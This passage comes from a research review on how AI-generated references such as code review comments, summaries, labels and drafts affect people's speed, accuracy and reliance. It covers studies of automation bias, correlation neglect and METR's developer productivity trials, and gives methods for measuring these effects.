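Companies mostly use automated review on pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposes for a product. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied three projects at the appliance maker Beko, where a tool based on GPT-4 commented on each pull request and human reviewers could still add their own comments.

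The average time from opening a pull request to closing it rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the tool arrived. Results differed between the projects.

| Project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
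| 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The only project that got faster was also the one in which human reviewers nearly stopped commenting. Perhaps the tool had already made the comments they would have made, or perhaps the reviewers looked less carefully. Cihan and colleagues didn't count the faults that reached the finished product, so we can't tell which from their data.

The study compares the periods before and after the tool arrived, so other changes could have affected how long pull requests took to close. Much of the data comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. Closing times also include hours when nobody was working on the pull request. Some of the extra time may have been well spent, since developers had to deal with an average of 3.65 comments from the tool per pull request.

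*DeputyDev* (2025), by the makers of the review tool of that name, reports the opposite effect on time. In a randomised experiment with more than 200 engineers, reviews took significantly less time with the tool. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 23% less time per pull request and 40% less per line of code. If both figures come from the same totals, pull requests in the group with the tool had about 28% more lines of code, so the two groups may have had different kinds of work. The figures also don't measure how many faults the reviews caught.

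How a tool presents its suggestions can also affect how long people take. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial from late 2024 in which a model turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. Reviewers who saw these fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when reviewers had to click to see the fixes. The trial tested fixes, not fault lists, but a list could also show details only on request.

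How often developers act on AI comments varies widely. At Beko, they marked 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Steenhoek and colleagues in which 17 professional developers tried a security tool, based partly on GPT-4, on their own companies' code. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems.

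These percentages measure different things. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers only had to leave a comment in the review to keep it, whereas adopting a code suggestion means changing the product. At Beko, developers had to label each comment before they could close the pull request, and some may have chosen "resolved" without making the change. Before comparing tools by acceptance rate, a buyer should check what developers had to do for a comment or suggestion to count as accepted.

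Two reports of developers' experiences are less favourable than the DeputyDev result. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025), nine experienced developers used a tool built on open models such as Llama 2 and Code Llama for fifteen days, and four said it saved them time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. That is only a correlation, and teams with the heaviest workloads may have been the most likely to adopt the tools.

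### What newer models change

The three controlled experiments used models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind current ones. More recent systems still miss many faults. The best system in *CR-Bench-v2*, which includes tests of GPT-5.2, caught about a third of the known defects, so a person who checked only the faults on such a list would miss most of the defects. The GPT-4 lists contained a larger share of the planted faults, 42%, but the newer systems aren't necessarily worse, because the benchmark uses different and possibly harder defects.

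Newer models may help most where people wouldn't have looked at all. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged criticisms that GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 had written of published papers. Several were impressed that the models had examined the code behind a paper, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it. Unaided recall in the formula is close to zero for such faults, so a list can hardly lower recall.

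However, experts may find these entries the hardest to check. One scientist thought a criticism was correct but had not read all of the code. Another checked two criticisms with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This is quicker than reading the code, but a second model may make the same mistake as the first. Running the code on a case that should fail would be stronger evidence.

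## When the reference misleads

A false entry in a fault list wastes the reader's time if they reject it and puts an error in their work if they accept it. Summaries, labels and drafts can cause the same two harms. They can also shift a reader's judgement part of the way towards a suggestion, or keep the reader's attention on whatever they mention. These harms need different remedies, but an overall accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them.

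### How each kind of harm shows in the data

People who accept a wrong statement in a reference repeat its mistake. Analysts who misread a function without help will do so in various ways, so if most of those with a summary misread it in the same way, and the summary contains that mistake, the summary probably caused it. The wrong answers about postorder fit this pattern.

Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, found the same thing with live assistance. Sixteen people used two GPT-4 chat assistants to do tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, and often followed the assistants' instructions word for word even when these were wrong. Users couldn't tell that one assistant was more accurate than the other.

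A suggestion can also shift a judgement without replacing it. If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the suggestion has moved the answer halfway. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it. A shift toward the suggestion does harm only if it takes the answer further from the truth. When the answers are categories, a shift means that people who saw the suggestion choose it more often than people who didn't.

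A reference can narrow people's attention. The code reviewers, for example, commented on fewer lines when they had a list. This narrowing is easiest to see when researchers measure recall separately for items the reference mentions and items it leaves out.

If checking a reference takes more time than the reference saves, people take longer and are no more accurate. But people who spend a long time on a reference aren't always checking it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) analysed logs of people using a chatbot. In a quiz, those who relied on it too much kept returning to its responses, while those who relied on it less consulted it once and then worked independently.

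### Comparing answers before and after

In the most direct test, researchers record a person's judgement, show them a reference they know to be right or wrong, and then record the person's final judgement. The first judgement shows whether a mistake was already there. Researchers should choose at random which items get a wrong reference, or the wrong references may end up on the hardest items. They also need some people to judge twice without a reference, because people sometimes change their minds anyway.

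The informative cases are those in which the first answer and the reference disagree and one of them is right.

| | Person keeps first answer | Person changes to the reference's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right, first answer wrong | Missed correction | Helpful change |
| Reference wrong, first answer right | Correct resistance | Harmful change |

Each row gives a rate:

helpful change rate = helpful changes / (helpful changes + missed corrections)

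harmful change rate = harmful changes / (harmful changes + correct resistance)

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four outcomes under different names. Many studies report "relative AI reliance", which is the helpful change rate, and "relative self-reliance", which is one minus the harmful change rate. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas and credits them to Schemmer and colleagues.

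Suppose an analyst's answers differ from the AI summaries' answers on 40 functions, and the summaries are right about 25 of them and the analyst about 15. The analyst switches to the summary's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where it is right (80%) and 6 of the 15 where it is wrong (40%), for a net gain of 14 correct answers. If the summaries had been right about only 10 of the 40, the same rates would have produced 8 helpful changes and 12 harmful ones, a net loss of 4. Whether an analyst with these rates benefits can therefore depend on which model wrote the summaries.

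### How pathologists changed their answers

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with advice from an AI image model that finds and classifies cells. They saw the model's estimate for each image, the cells it had marked and some example images. People may react differently to a fluent report written by a language model.

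An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, pathologists switched to the AI's side of the threshold. These switches corrected 29 errors and made 38 correct estimates wrong.

| | Kept first answer | Changed to the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
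| AI right, first answer wrong | Not given | 29 |
| AI wrong, first answer right | Not given | 38 |

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 harmful changes in 560 assessments. The 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so a harmful change was impossible in many of them. The rate must be higher among assessments in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist was initially right. It would be 19% if there were 200 of these and 38% if there were 100. The article doesn't say how many there were, but a reader could count them in the data published with it.

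In another pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI help in only 0.6% of observations. That share depends partly on how often the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show that these pathologists were better at resisting bad advice. They may have received less of it.

The pathologists' estimates improved on average, even though harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results are possible because a small shift across the 25% threshold can turn a correct judgement into a wrong one, while a large improvement from 80% to 60% leaves the judgement unchanged. The difference between 38 and 29 could also be due to chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if both kinds of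 change were equally likely.

Some of the 67 changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who is unsure whether an image is above 25% might judge it differently two weeks later even without advice, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often this happens.

The pathologists relied more on the AI when its figure was closer to the truth than their first estimate. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 in those cases and 0.30 when it was further from the truth. But this difference exaggerates their ability to spot bad advice. Someone whose first estimate was badly off will tend to do better on a second try even without the AI, and that improvement also moves their answer towards an accurate AI figure.

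The pathologists had only ten seconds for half of the images. Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the time limit, at 19 out of 280 in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 points without it. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from an error about 4 points smaller under time pressure to one about 21 points larger.

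The evidence that pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure is stronger. Across nearly all the images, a version of the weight of advice, a measure of this reliance, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Greater reliance would make errors larger when the AI's figure is far off, so it is plausible that time pressure made those errors larger, although the 38 cases can't establish it.

### What suggested labels did to people's own

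Researchers often sort interview quotes by theme, and a language model can suggest the themes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested such suggestions with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, workers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines and chose from 20 labels. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's labels as a list or already highlighted on the form.

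The suggestions did not save time. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Workers who received suggestions also had to answer a short question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some of the extra time.

Workers with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. Their results on built-in test questions did not change significantly, so the extra confidence doesn't seem to reflect better understanding.

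GPT-4's suggestions changed the workers' labels a great deal. The workers' majority choices included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. The unaided group applied the label for people who based vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotes, while a group that saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. A health department using the aided labels would think this motive was nearly five times as common as one using the unaided labels would.

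Schroeder and colleagues can't say how many of these changes were mistakes, because the themes are open to interpretation. GPT-4 may have suggested some that people had overlooked. But the changes make the aided labels useless as ground truth for testing GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the higher score came entirely from the change in the workers' labels.

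### Why agreement can be weak evidence

People become more confident when a reference agrees with them. Agreement is stronger evidence when they and the model that wrote the reference tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a reader and a model each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions and are right on 94% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question and are right on 80%, so agreement gives the reader no reason to be more confident.

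Different models can also make the same mistake, as in the false report about OpenSSL. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, labels from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched the labels of unaided people (0.47 and 0.44). This agreement can't show whether both models detected something that people missed or both got the themes wrong in the same way.

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. Suppose an analyst has two clues about whether a function is malicious. A suspicious web address triples the odds that it is, and its behaviour in a test divides them by four. Starting from even odds, the analyst multiplies 3 by 1/4 and gets odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. A model given only the web address then outputs odds of 3 to 1. An analyst who treats this as new evidence multiplies by three again and gets 9 to 4,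 or 69%. The analyst now calls the function malicious because they have counted the web address twice.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, showed mathematically that this can make people less accurate even when the AI's advice is informative. The same MIT-led team extended the theory and applied it to data in a later paper, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. For someone who trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap, advice lowers accuracy when

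*A* < (2*λ* − 1)*H*

where *A* and *H* measure how informative the AI's evidence and the person's evidence are, and *λ* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the overlap is half or less, advice never does harm in this way. If it is 90%, advice does harm when the AI's evidence is less than 80% as informative as the person's.

The loss of accuracy is small, however. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone and shares 90% of the AI's evidence. Under Kong and colleagues' equations, an AI that is right less than about 74% of the time would make this person less accurate, but by less than one percentage point at worst. Unjustified confidence may be the greater danger, since someone who thinks two independent sources agree has less reason to look for a third.

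Kong and colleagues' data don't show people ignoring overlap completely. The data come from 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then again after seeing a response from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, which left little room for double counting.

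The workers' main problem was trusting the AI too little. They gave its evidence just over a quarter of the ideal weight, and those who used GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Overlap was about 20% for maths questions and close to zero for moral ones, but it could matter more when a person and a model study the same material in similar ways.

### Judging before looking

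Whether it helps to commit to an answer before seeing the reference depends on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's offer, with access to a GPT-4o chatbot for some, all or none of that time. Essays gained points mainly for valid arguments and use of sources.

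| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People who started alone and got the chatbot late did worst when they had 10 minutes, but those who started alone tended to do best when they had 30. The differences between the 30-minute groups were not statistically significant, but the change in pattern between 10 and 30 minutes was (p < 0.001).

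People who had the chatbot from the start added hardly any arguments of their own in the extra 20 minutes, while those who got it late added nearly two. The late group's essays were also less one-sided than those of people who never had the chatbot, which suggests that late advice can broaden a judgement someone has already formed. The chatbot gave live assistance, so this is only indirect evidence about prepared references.

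People don't always need to form their own view before seeing the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Making an unaided judgement before consulting the reference takes time. If an analyst takes 60 minutes to explain a program alone and 10 more to compare the explanation with a model's summaries, the job takes 70 minutes, so the summaries save no time and can only help by improving accuracy. A quick provisional answer takes less time but probably gives less protection against misleading summaries.

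### Links to source evidence

A link lets the reader check a statement against its source, but it can also make a wrong statement more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a citation that supported it, the helpful change rate was 77%, compared with 34% without one, and the harmful change rate was 65%, compared with 8%.

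The physicians themselves judged whether each citation supported the advice. Those who already found the advice convincing may have been more likely to say that a citation supported it, so the citations didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. But nothing in the figures suggests that citations alone protect people from wrong advice.

Explanations written by the AI can also fail to help people resist wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice.

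Reading the underlying evidence may work better than reading an explanation of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. These are correlations, and people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

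A link provides a check only if someone opens it. If finding each relevant passage takes 30 seconds, checking 20 statements takes ten minutes, which could use up much of the time the reference saved.

### Marked uncertainty

Marking the statements a model is unsure about could help people focus their checking where it is most useful. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Life Science Network's repost of the MIT announcement of Kong and colleagues' work, suggests showing a radiologist the model's uncertainty, but the researchers didn't test this.

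A simulation by Kong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy could improve. When a worker and the AI disagreed, the researchers replaced the worker's choice with the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and how often the model answered that question correctly. Accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama it fell by 1.4 points, probably because the workers had been able to judge the reasoning in Llama's responses, which the simulation didn't take into account. Real users would rarely have such good information about a model's reliability.

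Marks take seconds to read and can save time, but only if they are in the right places. Suppose 6 of 20 summaries are wrong, and the marks cover 8 summaries, including 4 of the wrong ones. At two minutes each, checking only the marked summaries takes 16 minutes, compared with 40 for all 20. But it misses two wrong summaries, which the reader has less reason to doubt because they are unmarked.

### Training with seeded errors

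Practice on references with planted mistakes could teach people what a model's errors look like. The evidence is indirect. Acosta and colleagues planted errors in radiology drafts to test the drafts, not to train readers.

The closest evidence comes from earlier MIT research on teaching people when to rely on an AI. MIT News reported in 2022 that people saw examples of questions the AI got right or wrong, then wrote rules such as "This AI is not good at predicting flowers." According to MIT HST, only half of those trained formed an accurate picture of the AI's strengths, and even they were right only 63% of the time, partly because they didn't always follow their own rules. Such rules can also go out of date when the model changes.

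Seeded errors are more clearly useful for measuring how well someone checks. If a reader catches 12 of 20, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. At two minutes per item, the check takes 40 minutes. Someone must also plant the errors, keep a list of them and remove any the reader missed before anyone uses the work.

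## What surveys and interviews add to timed measures

Timings and scores show how long people took with a reference and what they got right. Researchers use surveys and interviews to find out what those measures miss, including how the work felt, why a result came out as it did, and which tasks people kept out of the study. Many also ask how much time the AI saved, but those answers are much less reliable because people have to estimate how long the task would have taken without it.

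### What each instrument records

A rating scale records how strongly someone agrees with a statement, or where they place something between two extremes. A high average shows that people hold an opinion, but not that it is right. In the study of decompiler labels, people preferred names that produced no measured gain, and the online workers who saw GPT-4's labels felt more confident but did not finish sooner.

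The NASA-TLX questionnaire measures workload by combining ratings of mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. The System Usability Scale turns answers to ten statements about a tool into a score from 0 to 100. A tool that is pleasant to use but often wrong can score well on both. In the pilot by Acosta and colleagues, all three readers found the drafting system easy to use and said it took less mental effort than a template, including the one whose average reporting time had gone up.

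In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking as they work. This captures reasons they would soon forget, such as that they skipped a function because its summary sounded harmless. Talking takes time and may make people more careful, so researchers should keep these sessions separate from timed ones. Screen recordings disturb people less, but they show only what someone did.

Interviews let researchers follow up on a surprising answer, though a leading question can suggest the answer they hope for. Researchers usually summarise what people say by coding it, which means grouping similar remarks into themes and counting or describing each theme. In open coding, researchers take the themes from the answers instead of from a list made beforehand.

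### Rating revisions of one's own requirements

Only participants can answer some questions, such as whether a text expresses what they meant. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, asked 26 software students and professionals to write five requirements each for a new code editor. GPT-4o rewrote the requirements using details of each person's background, and participants compared all 130 revisions with their originals.

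Participants typically rated the revision "better" for fit with their intent, readability, reasoning and lack of ambiguity. In 43% of cases, they said it added something important they had not mentioned. These answers are good evidence about experience, since the person who wrote a requirement is the best judge of what it was supposed to mean.

Participants also said whether each revision contained a factual or logical error, and here their experience seemed to matter.

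| Participants | Revisions rated | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| 16 with less experience | 80 | 1 (1%) |
| 10 with more experience | 50 | 6 (12%) |

If errors were equally common in both sets, the less experienced group should have reported about ten errors. They probably missed some, and Mircea and colleagues also think experienced people were more alert to errors. By chance alone, at least six of the seven reports would come from the experienced group only about 1% of the time, although this calculation treats the 130 revisions as independent.

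However, each person checked only their own requirements, and there was no answer key. The difference in reported errors may have arisen because experienced people wrote more specialised requirements, which GPT-4o got wrong more often. Giving everyone the same revisions to check would settle this. The two groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly, so a survey with only rating scales would have missed the difference in reported errors.

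The counts from the coded answers depended heavily on the question. Mircea and colleagues counted nine mentions of lost meaning, lost focus or drifting off topic when they asked about weaknesses. However, 20 of the 26 participants said no when asked whether any important details had gone missing.

### What developers believed and what the clock showed

The best evidence on estimates of time saved comes from a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report on 16 programmers who maintained widely used software projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

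Developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The AI helped during the work, so the trial doesn't show how references prepared beforehand affect speed.

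For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results amount to the following.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | 76 |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 80 |
| Measurement | 119 |

The developers had expected to save 24% of their time and later believed they had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

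The developers recorded their own working time accurately. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% when calculated from their records and 25% when calculated from the length of the recordings. They misjudged only how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

Their forecasts also made the measurement more precise. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F* + error

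where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the forecast time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^*β* − 1, so a *β* of about 0.17 means 19% longer. Including *F* allows for the difficulty of each task. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and a simple comparison of average times would have put the slowdown at 34%.

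Developers could also tell roughly where AI would help more. They were not slower on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. People may therefore rank tasks sensibly by how much AI helps, yet be wrong about its average effect, even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

The measured slowdown is out of date, because most of the work took place in February and March 2025 with models much weaker than current ones. Becker and colleagues also noted at the time that AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

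### Explaining a measured result

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' overconfidence in AI and their deep knowledge of their own projects. The researchers drew many of the details from interviews and notes, and used other data to help check them.

One developer said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me" in a specialised part of the code that they maintained. The timings fit this, since developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. Others complained about waiting for the AI. One passed the time on Twitter, while another never waited more than about 20 seconds. But recordings showed that waiting took about 4% of the time on tasks with AI, so it can explain only a small part of the slowdown. Checking and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9%.

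These explanations are tentative. Becker and colleagues often asked developers targeted questions to test their own early ideas, so they could not rule out bias in the answers. They also had too few tasks to compare many subgroups reliably.

Participants' accounts mattered even more in METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Taken alone, these figures suggest a modest saving or none.

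Surveys and conversations with developers gave METR good reasons to doubt its timed results. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how much time to record. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

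Suppose AI saves 40 minutes on one task in five and 5 minutes on each of the others, an average of 12 minutes per task. If developers withhold every task with a large saving from the experiment, the measured average is 5 minutes. METR doesn't know how many tasks are missing from its data or how much AI would have helped with them, so it can't tell how distorted its results are. In February 2026, it concluded that the data were unreliable. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but said it had only very weak evidence of how much.

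The claim that the measured saving would have been larger with the withheld tasks included relies on developers' expectations. Those expectations were badly wrong in the first trial, but developers did rank tasks fairly well by how much AI would help. The withheld tasks were therefore probably ones where AI helped more than usual, even if developers exaggerated how much.

### METR's later estimates

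METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

Speed and value differ partly because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose an analyst uses AI summaries to document all 20 functions of a program in an hour, and the same work would have taken three hours by hand. She can honestly report a threefold speed-up. But without the summaries she would have documented only the six functions that mattered, which would also have taken about an hour. The summaries saved her no time, but they gave her notes on 14 less important functions.

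Estimates that don't rely on people's memories can have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to judge how long software engineers' output would have taken without AI. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. METR (2026), in a note on records of work with coding agents, also calls the estimated time savings a soft upper limit on the real gain.

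METR has other reasons to doubt the size of the gains reported in its survey. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may not be typical.

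Surveys inside AI companies have similar weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and judged that a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about risk. It objected to the sample size and to the framing and coarseness of the questions, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the effect of coding agents from the volume of code instead (Kwa, 2026). He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that the agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code for the same amount of forecast work and still took longer, although the difference in code could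 have been due to chance (p = 0.16). Kwa presents the estimate as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree. A substantial speed-up by mid-2026 is plausible, but neither the survey nor the volume of code measures it directly.

### A reported halving of reading time

In *NV-Reason-CT*, two radiologists each read ten CT scans and reported taking 26.25 minutes per scan without AI and 13.13 with it. They first read each scan unaided. After a short distraction, they read the same scan again with the model's reasoning and a draft report, which they could copy and edit.

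The second reading would probably have been quicker even without AI, because the radiologists already knew what was in the scan. Suppose a radiologist spends 16 minutes interpreting the images and 10 writing the report the first time. If interpretation takes only 5 minutes the second time and the AI draft cuts the writing to 8, the total falls from 26 minutes to 13. The radiologist would correctly report that the time halved, even though the draft saved only two minutes.

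In all 20 responses, the radiologists strongly agreed that the AI had reduced the time needed to write the report. This shows only that two experienced people found the draft convenient once they had read the scan. That is useful to know when designing a tool, but it doesn't measure how much time they would save on a new patient.

The radiologists couldn't reliably judge some of the other statements. They agreed almost unanimously that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but someone who had been misled without noticing would agree too. They also said they hadn't missed anything in their unaided readings. Checking either claim would require an independent answer key.

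In *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), three readers each interpreted 116 bone and joint X-ray cases with and without a model's help. After adjustment for order and differences between readers, assisted readings took 16% less time (95% confidence interval 6% to 25%). The readers differed a great deal.

| Reader | Median without help | Median with help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 s | 52.5 s |
| 2 | 25 s | 27 s |
| 3 | 39 s | 19.5 s |

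A study of only the third reader would have reported a halving. Reading X-rays is different work from reading CT scans, so these results don't contradict *NV-Reason-CT*, but they show that a study of two radiologists can establish little about others.

### Why people misjudge the time saved

Becker and colleagues tested whether faulty time records, the simplest explanation, could account for the gap between how fast developers in their trial believed they worked and how fast they actually worked. Screen recordings largely ruled this out. They also considered whether AI had led developers to do more work on each task, which could have made them feel productive even as tasks took longer. Developers who said this had happened lost less time than the others, which is evidence against that explanation, but this evidence also relies on self-reports.

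Some developers in the trial said that AI reduced the effort of their work, though at least one noticed no difference. Easier work may feel faster, but the trial did not test whether lower effort caused people to overestimate the time saved. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, so they probably valued something about it.

Fading memory may also explain some of the error in developers' later estimates, since the exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after each developer's last task. But the developers' forecasts before starting were wrong by about as much, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could test how much it matters by asking some people immediately after the work and others a month later.

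Participants may want to please the researchers. Mircea and colleagues list this as a possible bias in their study, where a moderator guided people through the survey, but they did not test for it. A wish to please can't easily explain the forecasts by METR's outside experts, who were paid more for accurate answers and still expected larger time savings than the developers did. A general belief that AI saves time may be enough to inflate an estimate.

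People may also report their own time accurately but overlook extra work that falls on colleagues. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt AI had made them more productive, while company records showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing code. Later records from 22,000 developers showed that individual gains had persisted, but review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster. These figures don't come from an experiment, so AI may not have caused all of the increase.

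### What to ask, and when

The most useful questions are about things that participants know and researchers can't see.

| When to ask | Question | What the answer is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before people learn whether they will have the reference | How long would this task take you with it, and without it? | Adjusting for difficulty and comparing expectations with results |
| After every task, in both conditions | How much effort did it take? How sure are you of your answer? | Comparing effort, and comparing confidence with accuracy |
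| After every task with the reference | Which statements did you check, and which were wrong? | Finding errors that people overlook |
| After the last task, before anyone sees the results | Which tasks did you avoid or abandon, and why? Did you do other work while waiting? | Finding missing tasks and unreliable times |
| Some weeks later | Do you still use the material, and for what? | Learning what people value once the study is over |

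Asking participants which statements in the reference were wrong is better than asking whether it was misleading, because researchers can score the answers against the ground truth. An interviewer can then ask participants about particular errors they missed. Open questions should come before any that mention the researchers' theories.

If researchers ask how much time the reference saved, they should specify the same tasks finished to the same standard, and publish the answer beside the measured time. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about gains in value, since they may be less biased than the people doing the work. Researchers should test this approach before relying on it, because the outside experts' estimates in the 2025 trial were less accurate than the developers'.

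Researchers should also ask people why they declined to take part or dropped out. In METR's second experiment, the developers who did not take part were often the ones who expected most from AI, and researchers could not have learned this from the recorded times.

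## Who gains, and what people can do afterwards without AI

Beginners may gain most from AI because it supplies knowledge they lack, while experts already know most of what it could provide. But experts may instead gain most because they can tell when the AI is wrong.

A simple model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) gives some support to each. If a worker can solve a share *x* of problems alone, the share they can attempt with AI is

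*x* + *r*(1 − *x*)

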